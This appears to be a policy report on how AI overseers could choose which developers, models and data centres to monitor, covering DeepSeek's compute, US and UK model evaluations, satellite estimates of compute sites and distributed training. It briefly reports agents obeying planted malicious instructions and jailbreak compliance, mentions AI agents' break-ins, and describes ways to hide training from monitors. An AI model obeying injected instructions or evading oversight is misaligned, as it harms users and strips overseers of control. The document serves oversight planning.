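The formula 6 × N × D gives a first estimate of V3's training compute, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Other published estimates for V3 go up to about 5 × 10^24, so it used between a third and a half of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the May 2025 version of R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

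Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of hiding computation. It reported 2.8 million hours of work on Nvidia's H800 chips. To perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each chip would have to average about 330 trillion a second, roughly a third of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. That is quite achievable, so DeepSeek's figures are at least consistent with each other. They cover only the final training run and leave out failed experiments and earlier research. So does the famous cost of under $6 million, which assumes $2 per chip-hour. On the same assumption, Data Phoenix puts the cost of Meta's Llama 3 405B at just over $60 million. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* rated V3 as extremely good for the computation it used.

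Epoch AI estimates that seven open-weight Chinese models released between May 2025 and January 2026 were also trained with less compute than the EU's threshold, using 4.0 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The May 2025 version of R1 scores 142 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The original GPT-4 scores 126, though it used about five times as much training compute.

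### Capability without a large new training run

Part of the explanation is reinforcement learning. A developer has a trained model attempt problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code, and adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek's method samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each with the group's average, which avoids the need to train a second model to judge them. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 this way cost $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3's training run.

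For the May 2025 version of R1, DeepSeek did more of this training on the same base model. In CAISI's tests, R1 went from solving 25.4% of real software problems to 44.6%, and its score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose from 16.7% to 35.5%. An overseer that counted only the initial training runs would have recorded no change.

Z.ai did something similar in August 2026 with GLM-5.3. According to the company's model card, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and all its gains came from later training. It more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on benchmarks for exploiting software flaws, and Z.ai wrote that hacking ability had grown faster than it expected. If the developer did not expect such fast growth, an outside overseer could hardly have predicted it from Z.ai's inputs.

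A model can also become more capable by using more computation when it runs, either to reason for longer or to make several attempts and keep the best. If it solves a task on 20% of independent attempts and something can check the answers, at least one of ten attempts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. None of this computation is part of training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that the EU's threshold may therefore miss the source of a reasoning model's capability, unless lawyers stretch the Act's wording on cumulative training compute quite far.

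In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so another company has already paid for much of the learning. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. K3's relatively weak hacking results lend the accusation some support, according to The Decoder. This is thin evidence, since a model can be worse at hacking than at other coding for many reasons.

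All three methods shorten the time between the first visible sign of a rise and the rise itself, and they let more developers catch up with the leaders. Caputo suspects that regulators have relied on there being a few well-known leading companies, and he doubts that a general sense of which models matter will be enough once there are many more.

### The signals before January 2025

Specialists had noticed DeepSeek well before investors did. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, had written about it for months, and later remarked that "the company is not new, but the obsessive hype is." SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, claimed in November 2024 that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. DeepSeek had also published its methods. In early 2024 it described the reinforcement learning technique it later used for R1. Liang said in interviews that he hired mainly young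 graduates of Chinese universities.

It is tempting to conclude that anyone paying attention would have put DeepSeek on a watch list. But other developers showed similar signals and faded:

- The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in September 2023. By the formula above it took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than V3, and it topped a well-known leaderboard of open models. The institute has not come near the front since.
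- Inflection AI, an American start-up with famous founders, reported using about 10^25 FLOP on a model in November 2023 and was planning a cluster of 22,000 advanced chips. Microsoft hired most of its staff four months later.
- 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, also topped the open leaderboard in late 2023. It gave up training the largest models at about the time R1 came out.

A signal should move a developer up the list only to the extent that it is more common among developers that rise than among those that don't. Suppose one in twenty lesser-known developers will rise in the next year, which gives each odds of 1 to 19. If 90% of those that rise have a large cluster and good papers, but so do 45% of the rest, this signal doubles the odds and raises the chance from 5% to about 10%. A signal found in 60% of those that rise and 5% of the rest multiplies the odds by twelve, raising the chance to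 about 39%. These percentages are invented, but the cases of Falcon and Inflection suggest that chips and leaderboard places are more like the weaker signal.

The best candidate for a strong signal is R1-Lite-Preview, which showed that DeepSeek had a working version of a new method ten weeks after OpenAI first showed one. Moonshot and Alibaba previewed reasoning models the same month without causing alarm. Each was later, for a time, the leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, so all three developers became important. But three cases chosen afterwards don't prove much, and the signal came only two months before R1.

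V3's unusual capability for its compute was a second good signal of DeepSeek's future importance, but V3 was released only 25 days before R1. DeepSeek's hiring would probably not have changed anyone's assessment, since many Chinese laboratories recruit from the same universities.

A developer's importance also depends on more than how capable its models are. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. A month after release, it had only 10% as many downloads on the platform Hugging Face as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point. An overseer that expected Moonshot to become a second DeepSeek would have looked mistaken until Moonshot released K3 in July 2026.

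### What the American tests found, and how late

CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its first DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI compared R1, the May version of R1 and the later V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

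The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Agents running on its most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These weaknesses matter to people who use DeepSeek's models in good faith, but they matter less for deliberate misuse, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

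CAISI published these results on 30 September 2025, more than eight months after R1's release. According to the Just Security article, whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department, CAISI tested R1 within a week, but the results sat for months because the Commerce Department's leadership was indecisive. Later assessments came out much faster.

| Model | Release | Results published | Delay | Main finding on capability |
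|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 days | Well behind American models, as was the newer V3.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | Best Chinese model, but only modestly better than V3.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days | About 6 months behind overall, 4 months on hacking |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, well behind the leaders |

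Some of the remaining delay was administrative, since CAISI (2026) dated its GLM-5.2 assessment 8 July but released it nine days later. The think-tank report that Huxiu translated recommends having results within 72 hours of a major release.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows why an overseer might want its own tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had fixed its benchmarks in advance and included two that V4's developers could not have trained on. V4 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on mathematics, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, and 46% to 79% on a partly private test of abstract reasoning.

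To combine such scores, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. If model i has ability θ and task j has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from all the results at once, giving its five subject areas equal weight. It then rescales ability so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so V4 would succeed about 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. The calculation assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. This is doubtful for V4, which is nearly level in mathematics but far behind in hacking.

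CAISI's motives call for some caution, because its mandate includes defending American interests and the Commerce Secretary presented the first DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". But choosing the benchmarks in advance limits how far political pressure could shape the later results, and AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reached a broadly similar view of the gap in hacking ability.

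Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models at building web interfaces. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. K3 did complete a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. An overseer worried about cyberattacks would therefore have ranked Moonshot differently from one worried about American market share.

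Working quickly meant that CAISI and AISI ran only a selection of their tests and based their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark. That seems a good trade-off for a first look, particularly since the results came out four days before Moonshot was due to make K3 downloadable.

### How the testing bodies choose models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* adds voluntary agreements with private developers and gives priority to demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Neither document specifies which Chinese models to test. CAISI seems to test whichever model has just taken the lead, since it described Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 as the best or probably the best of their kind so far.

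AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the institute picked GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro because each was a candidate to lead open-weight models in hacking when it came out. AISI had tested open-weight models internally in 2025, but according to Just Security, K3 was the first Chinese model for which it published a standalone assessment.

Testing the likely leader is a sensible use of a small staff, because no one can download a more capable model than the leader's. But it gives little early warning. Under this rule, DeepSeek would probably have become due for testing with V3, less than a month before R1. The rule also misses a developer in third or fourth place that is about to advance quickly, and any less capable model that is far more widely used.

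### How often the order changes

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year from March 2023. Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead was o1's, at a little over three months. The Decoder reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and typically lasts about seven weeks.

That count exaggerates the turnover among developers because it includes cases where a company replaced its own best model. Of the first four changes after September 2024 in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, two were from one OpenAI model to another. On Epoch AI's scores, the lead then passed between OpenAI and Google four times from August 2025 to April 2026. Some of the margins were tiny. GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro with 153.7 points against 153.5, a difference too small to justify moving oversight staff, since the uncertainty on each score was several points.

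The order was less stable among Chinese developers of open-weight models. CAISI's assessments put Moonshot first in November 2025, DeepSeek in April 2026, Z.ai in June and, at least on hacking, Moonshot again in July. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST. But the lead changes much more often than new contenders appear, and an overseer already watching all three developers would only have had to reorder its list. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) records that Z.ai dates from 2019 and has released language models since 2021, so an overseer had plenty of time to add it.

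The distance between open-weight models and the leaders gives another measure of how quickly a watch list goes out of date.

| Estimate published | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Five subject areas, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General capability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
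| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates don't show a clear trend, and they differ at least as much by method as by date. (Epoch AI's estimates for October 2025 and October 2026 come from its *Open-weight models*.) Even a single index can support different estimates of the lag. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag in May 2026 corresponds to 8 points, but at the index's long-run rate of 14 points a year, the leading models would need almost seven months to gain that much. It seems safest to plan for the short end of the range, about four months.

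### How often to revise a watch list

R1-Lite-Preview, the best early signal, came 61 days before DeepSeek released R1. If an overseer reviews its list at fixed intervals, the chance that a review falls within those 61 days is roughly 61 divided by the interval in days. That chance is 34% for reviews every six months, 67% for quarterly reviews and 100% for monthly reviews.

If the overseer also needs 30 days to arrange tests or warn network defenders, a review is useful only in the first 31 days. The chance that a review falls within those days drops to 17% if reviews are half-yearly and 34% if they are quarterly, while monthly reviews are still just frequent enough. One case is a weak basis for a schedule, but Z.ai took 59 days to go from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, so two months may not be unusual.

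Time matters more for open-weight models because nobody can recall them once they are released. A foreign overseer probably could not have stopped DeepSeek from releasing R1, but it could have had testers ready and decided beforehand who would publish the results. That might have avoided most of the 253-day delay.

Reviews can be monthly if they are shallow. The reviewer would check new releases, benchmark results and downloads, and change a developer's priority only if the change was larger than the measurement error or the developer had reproduced a new method unusually fast. A major release should prompt a review before the next scheduled one. Deciding which developers belong on the list takes more work, but new names are rarer, so a quarterly review is probably enough. That review should also remove developers, because an overseer that still gave DeepSeek the attention it deserved in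 early 2025 would have less left for Moonshot and Z.ai.

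## Large compute clusters: which sites to watch when owners and tenants change

The best early sign of DeepSeek's R1 came only two months before the model itself. A large data centre gives more notice because it takes months to build. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing for Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, to February 2025 and its first working cluster to that October. At Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where the Chinese chip designer Huawei has a large campus, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the same steps to October 2023 and June 2025. An overseer watching both sites would have had eight months' warning in Memphis and twenty at Horinger.

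Such sites are also few and hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes systems with more than 100,000 AI chips that cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. A site stays in place when its owner merges with another company or is renamed.

However, the warning is only about capacity, and a developer may not need much of it. By DeepSeek's own figures, 2,000 chips could have trained V3 in about two months. No list of large sites would include a cluster that small, so an overseer would still need its watch list of developers.

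### How outsiders measure a site

Epoch AI maintains the most detailed public database of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find candidate sites through news reports and company announcements, then check satellite images for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Permits add details such as the number and capacity of the diesel generators, which air quality permits in the United States usually give.

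The researchers first estimate IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, from the cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

They divide by an overhead factor because lighting and power supplies also give off heat. At Google's site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit.

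The next step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74, Epoch AI's usual default, allows for the rest of the server and the networking equipment. A 100 MW site full of 1,000-watt chips would hold about 57,000 of them. To compare different chips, Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. If each of the site's chips matches 2.5 H100s, the site has about 144,000 H100-equivalents.

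Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The error can be larger if it misidentifies the type of cooling. Its model for cooling towers once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The site turned out to have a different kind of cooler. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

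The larger errors seem to come from guessing which chips a site contains. Epoch AI often has to infer this from what the owner bought a few months earlier. In June 2026 it estimated that a site of the Chinese company Alibaba had about 130,000 H100-equivalents. By September its estimate was 32,000, according to a copy of the data published by Globaia (2026), which lists the chips as H20s, a weaker Nvidia model made for the Chinese market. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a similar correction for Huawei's Wuhu campus. On 6 November the estimate dropped from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, although the power estimate barely changed. Satellite images are evidently much better for estimating how much electricity a site can use than how much computing it does.

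To use this method, an overseer would need to hire image analysts or buy the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public documentation does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, while SemiAnalysis sells its competing model to companies.

### Comparing Horinger with Colossus 2

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied these methods to one of China's largest AI sites. The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone because it has too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings, with cooling for about 286 MW of IT power.

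Epoch AI then multiplied by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use in the area, to get about 217 MW. Three of the four buildings, with about 170 MW between them, seemed to be running. The evidence included water vapour above a cooling tower, parked cars, and coloured "ghosts" in the images where fans had moved.

Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips at Horinger from what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100, and the total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 had 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger was about 7% as large.

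The interval for Horinger alone would allow its computing capacity to be anywhere from 3% to 13% of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2's figure is firmer because its owner has disclosed how many chips it installed. The gap in electrical power is much smaller, with Horinger at 18% of Colossus 2's IT power. Huawei's chips deliver less computing per megawatt, so an overseer that ranked sites by power would overrate Horinger by a factor of about 2.5.

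A better estimate is useful only if it could change the overseer's decision. No plausible correction would bring Horinger's estimate close to Colossus 2's, so an overseer choosing between those two would gain nothing from further measurement. It could help in choosing among Chinese sites, though. Cottier and Bye thought that two other Chinese campuses, including Wuhu, would probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's revised figure for Wuhu is lower than Horinger's but well inside Horinger's interval, so better information about the chips could easily reverse that order.

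The 7% figure was also soon out of date. By late November Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which reduced Horinger's share to 5.5%. Epoch AI expects Horinger's fourth building to open in late December, which would bring the share back to about 7%, but the fifth will probably not open until early 2028.

### What each further site adds

Public coverage of large compute clusters has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites in November 2025, with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with 44% of the total, according to its *AI data centers*. It now covers 99 sites with an estimated 46%, though the 90% confidence interval is wide (30% to 79%) because nobody knows the world total precisely.

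In Globaia's copy, the 86 sites had about 13.9 million H100-equivalents in September. If computing per unit of power hasn't changed since then, the current 99 sites have about 16.5 million and the world has about 36 million. The table uses the world total to show what an overseer gains by watching one more site.

| Sites, largest first | H100-equivalents | Share of world compute added | Running total |
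|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | 2.3% | 9.2% |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 770,000 | 2.1% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 2.1% | 13.5% |
| The other 94 tracked sites | about 11.7 million | 0.35% each, on average | 46% |

The coverage gained from each additional site falls quickly after the first few. If the remaining 54% of the world's compute were in sites of 50,000 H100-equivalents, an overseer would have to find nearly 400 of them, and each would add only 0.14% of the world's compute. The real number is probably lower, because some of the missing sites must be large. Only three of the 86 sites in September were in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources.

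After the five largest sites, size is a poor guide to which site to watch next. Those five serve Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (the AI business that SpaceX formed from the developer xAI). None belongs to Google, which spreads its chips across many sites. In Epoch AI's list from June 2026, fourteen Google sites together had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has now, but the largest had only about 310,000. An overseer already watching those five would learn more by adding a Google site than by adding another big site used by OpenAI.

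The ranking also depends on the date. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists each site's current and planned capacity. Only two of the five largest sites today, New Carlisle and Colossus 2, are also among the five largest by planned capacity. Another site in the planned top five, in New Mexico, was still under construction early this year. An overseer concerned with future importance could start talking to its owner now, while access is still easy to negotiate.

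### When the tenant changes and the building does not

One company often owns the chips that another uses. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic used six sites in the June list, all owned by Amazon, SpaceXAI or the cloud company Fluidstack, so an overseer that listed sites only by owner would miss Anthropic.

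A lease can suddenly change a site's importance. Data Center Map's *xAI Colossus 1* records that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to lease all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, the older site in Memphis, which had about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Until then, its chips had served xAI, a competitor with less computing than the leading developers. The building hadn't changed, but it now mattered to anyone watching Anthropic, whose agents' break-ins became public two months later.

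The same month, Anthropic also leased space in Colossus 2 (Data Center Map's *xAI Colossus 2*). That site now has three users: Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes coding tools. Sharing a site could save an overseer some effort, since an arrangement with one landlord might cover three developers. It also splits responsibility, because SpaceXAI controls physical access and the power supply, while a tenant decides what to train and how carefully to contain it.

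A merger can also change how much outsiders know about a site. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to TensorFeed, an online tracker. This had little immediate effect on Colossus 2, but its new parent company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and American law requires such a company to describe its business in a filing called an S-1. SpaceX's S-1 listed the number of chips and megawatts in each phase of Colossus 2, including an expansion that doubled the site's capacity by June. With these figures, outside researchers could replace their rough estimate with a fairly good one.

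A change of chip supplier can change which sites to watch, just as a change of tenant can. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek still generated most of its models' output on Western chips, and that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of its next model. The more DeepSeek moves to Huawei's Ascend chips, the more its future depends on Huawei's factories and on the few sites that have many of these chips.

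Those chips are scarce. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, which together equal roughly 690,000 H100s, or less than half of Colossus 2's current capacity. In September, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye 2026) put Huawei's total output of computing power at about 4% of Nvidia's. If DeepSeek reserved most of a campus like Horinger for one training run, that campus would become far more important than its 0.2% share of world compute suggests. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves many different users now.

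### Records that would reveal a change early

Satellite images can reveal a new building more than a year ahead, but not who will use it. Epoch AI often has to guess. In June 2026 it expected a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to become the world's largest in late 2027, but listed no user for it. In October it listed Meta as both owner and user, marked "speculative", and cut the site's projected capacity by more than a third. The same day it changed the owner of a large Chinese site from VNET, a data centre company, to ByteDance, which was also speculative.

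Public records such as tax agreements and building permits can name the company behind a project, and grid operators announce large new customers. At Horinger, the local government reported in a September notice that one building had passed its completion checks, about three months before Epoch AI expects it to open. But a permit names whoever is building, which may be a property company with no involvement in AI models.

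Only contracts reliably identify tenants, and they give much less notice. Anthropic's lease at Colossus 2 became public in May, and the company began using the site in June. Outsiders have had to rely on less regular sources for DeepSeek, such as its founder's leaked remarks about Huawei's systems, which Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examined in August 2026.

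An overseer with legal powers could close much of this gap by requiring the operators of large sites to report any tenant that takes more than, say, a tenth of their capacity, and to do so when they sign the contract. This would involve few companies and little paperwork. It would also help the overseer track companies that divide their own chips among several uses. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, may have had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google splits its computing between the laboratory, cloud customers and other products.

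### What governments would have to track

The most detailed lists of what to track come from people who want governments to be able to stop AI development. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, set out the measures that a halt would need. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Their measures include:

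- tracking past, current and future chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors
- concentrating chips in registered data centres, which inspectors would visit to check the inventory
- watching for the construction of new chip factories
- requiring developers to report what their models can do
- protecting whistleblowers

They also graded how ready each measure is. They see no technical obstacle to shipment tracking, inspections or mandatory reports, but chips that securely report their own location do not yet exist even as working prototypes. They gave only a middling grade to deciding which data centres need monitoring, so even supporters of strict controls consider the problem partly unsolved.

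*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that a government expecting a ban might stockpile chips for unmonitored use. It might also refuse to let anyone count the chips in its military data centres. Even an honest government would then have trouble proving to its rivals that it had no hidden chips.

Satellites are little help in finding stockpiled chips, because chips in storage need no cooling. An overseer can instead add up the chips that manufacturers have sold, subtract those at known sites and ask the buyers about the remainder. That remainder is currently very large. Horinger accounts for about 11% of all the 910C chips sold, and more than half of the world's AI compute is outside Epoch AI's database. Most of that compute is probably used for ordinary work in smaller data centres, but without mandatory declarations an overseer cannot distinguish those chips from a hidden reserve.

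Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold, because very few factories can make the chips. Even a government with no plans to restrict anything therefore has a reason to start recording sales early. He argues that slowing or steering AI development would take largely the same equipment as halting it. He concedes that such close monitoring is less useful to governments that rely mainly on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports.

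### Training across many sites

The main objection to watching large sites is that developers may stop needing them. In distributed training, separate clusters train one model and exchange results over a network. A developer could in principle spread a large training run across clusters that are each too small to attract attention.

How serious this objection is depends on the size of the training run. If chips achieve 30% of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, Horinger could perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about two and a half days. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about six and a half months. Developers can therefore cross the EU's threshold without distributing the run, using a site that no satellite survey would pick out. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s the same six and a half months. At about that scale, watching sites starts to work and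 the objection starts to matter.

Barnett replies that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder to train large models on them, or lower the cluster size at which monitoring begins. Internet providers could look for unusual patterns of data transfer between sites, though he accepts that a skilled opponent might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could also search for such projects directly.

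Spreading a run across many small clusters also gives an overseer more chances to notice it. Suppose the overseer has a 10% chance of detecting any one cluster. If a secret run needs 20 clusters and the chances are independent, the overseer will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The chances may well not be independent, because an organisation that can hide one cluster well can probably hide the others in the same way. Finding one would help only if the overseer recognised it as part of a larger run.

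None of these replies deals with better training methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 in two years. At the fastest, it would need fewer than 2,000 after one year, about as many as it would have taken to train V3 in two months. The overseer would then have to extend its list to ever smaller sites, each adding less coverage than the last. It would also have to act before training finished, because a model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a handful.

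## Choosing disease sampling sites: wastewater and citrus trees

Ranking compute clusters by their share of world computing treats each site as unrelated to the others. Epidemiologists can rarely treat sampling sites this way, because diseases spread between places, so a sample from one town also gives information about its neighbours. Two simulation studies, one of wastewater in linked towns and one of citrus trees in Florida, reach seemingly opposite conclusions about how these links affect the choice between monitoring many places and monitoring a few closely.

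### Two towns that share their infections

Infected people shed viruses and bacteria into the sewers, so a health authority can test wastewater for a disease without waiting for anyone to see a doctor. Impalli and colleagues consider an authority with two towns and one possible sampling site in each. It must decide how often to sample each town, and it may leave one out. The cost for each town is

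cost = k + a × f × T + c × I + s × N × P(false alarm)

The authority pays the set-up cost k only if it samples that town. Each sampling day costs a, f is the sampling frequency and T is the expected time until detection. By then the town has I infections on average, each costing c. The last term covers needless shutdowns, which cost s for each of the town's N residents. The authority chooses the two frequencies that minimise the total cost for both towns.

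The number of infections in town 1 grows according to

dI₁/dt = r₁ × I₁ + η × I₂

where r₁ is the growth rate within the town and η measures mixing, the rate at which infected people from town 2 add cases in town 1. The same equation applies to town 2 with the numbers swapped. Once a sample from either town tests positive, the authority shuts down both and the outbreak ends. A site in one town therefore protects the other as well, provided the disease gets there soon enough.

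How soon the faster town becomes the better place to sample depends heavily on mixing. In one of the study's examples, infections grow at a rate of 0.4 a day in one town and 0.2 in the other, so they double about every 1.7 and 3.5 days. If the outbreak starts with one case in the slower town and η is 0.01, the equations give about 60 cases there after 20 days and almost 150 in the faster town, which is then the better place to sample. If η is 0.001, the faster town has only about 15 cases by then and the slower town has 55.

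Impalli and colleagues first used algebra to solve a simplified version in which the chance of detection did not depend on how many people had the disease. They then dropped that assumption and simulated 100,000 outbreaks for each setting. In each simulation, the disease reaches one of two towns of 5,000 people at a random time. Every quarter of a day for 100 days, the program calculates the infected share of each town and uses it as the probability that a wastewater sample contains the pathogen. The authority takes ten samples on each sampling day. They compared schedules ranging from four times a day to once a fortnight, as well as no sampling.

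When the towns mixed enough, the cheapest plan was to sample only the town where infections grew faster. This plan sampled that town more often than the best two-site plans sampled either town. High set-up costs made a single site worthwhile at lower levels of mixing. If those costs were high enough, the cheapest plan was not to sample at all.

In another example, the towns differed only in the cost of each infection. With strong mixing between them, outbreaks reached about the same size in both, so the authority's choice of town to sample hardly mattered. Impalli and colleagues point out that a community with few sewers could therefore rely on samples from a neighbour that has them. An AI overseer could do the same for a developer that refuses access only if a second developer's results were as informative as the neighbouring town's.

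### What false alarms change

These results assume that tests never give false positives. When Impalli and colleagues raised the false-positive rate to 2% in an example with different growth rates, the cheapest plan was again to sample both towns.

The 2% applies to each sample, and one positive sample out of ten is enough for a shutdown. The chance of a false alarm on any one sampling day is therefore 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. A needless shutdown in this example costs 25,000 per town, whereas setting up a site costs 50.

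Impalli and colleagues describe sampling several sites less often as a safeguard against false alarms, but they don't fully explain why it works. A likely reason is that each sampling day risks a costly shutdown, so the authority wants fewer sampling days and needs to learn more from each. Sampling a second town probably reveals more than another day in the first, and setting up the extra site costs very little compared with a shutdown.

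The authority can also ask for more evidence before it acts. If it requires two positive samples out of ten, the chance of a false alarm drops from 18% to 1.6%. In the simulations, this reduced total costs, but requiring three positives raised them again because the authority missed too many outbreaks in their early stages.

False alarms would probably matter more to an AI overseer than to this authority. With the study's arrival rates, the disease appears after little more than three days on average, which leaves few opportunities for a false alarm beforehand. An overseer might test a harmless developer for years. If a monthly test gives a false alarm 10% of the time, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%, assuming the errors are independent. The overseer could not keep intervening after every positive result, so it would need a confirming test.

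### Why towns that plan separately may choose badly

So far one authority has planned for both towns. If each town plans for itself, it still benefits when its neighbour samples more, because both learn of the outbreak at the same time. But each town ignores the benefit to the other when it sets its budget, and may leave the sampling to its neighbour.

Impalli and colleagues compared the best joint plan with the Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither town would want to change on its own. The two sometimes coincided, including in several examples where the towns did not mix. Otherwise, the loss from separate planning varied unpredictably with the level of mixing, so stronger links between towns did not reliably mean that coordination would help more.

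Similarly, national AI overseers have a reason to wait for one another to test a model, because any of them can use another's published results. Britain and the United States avoided this problem with Kimi K3 by testing it together. A country that relies on another's tests also needs the results quickly, and the American results on DeepSeek's R1 came far too late.

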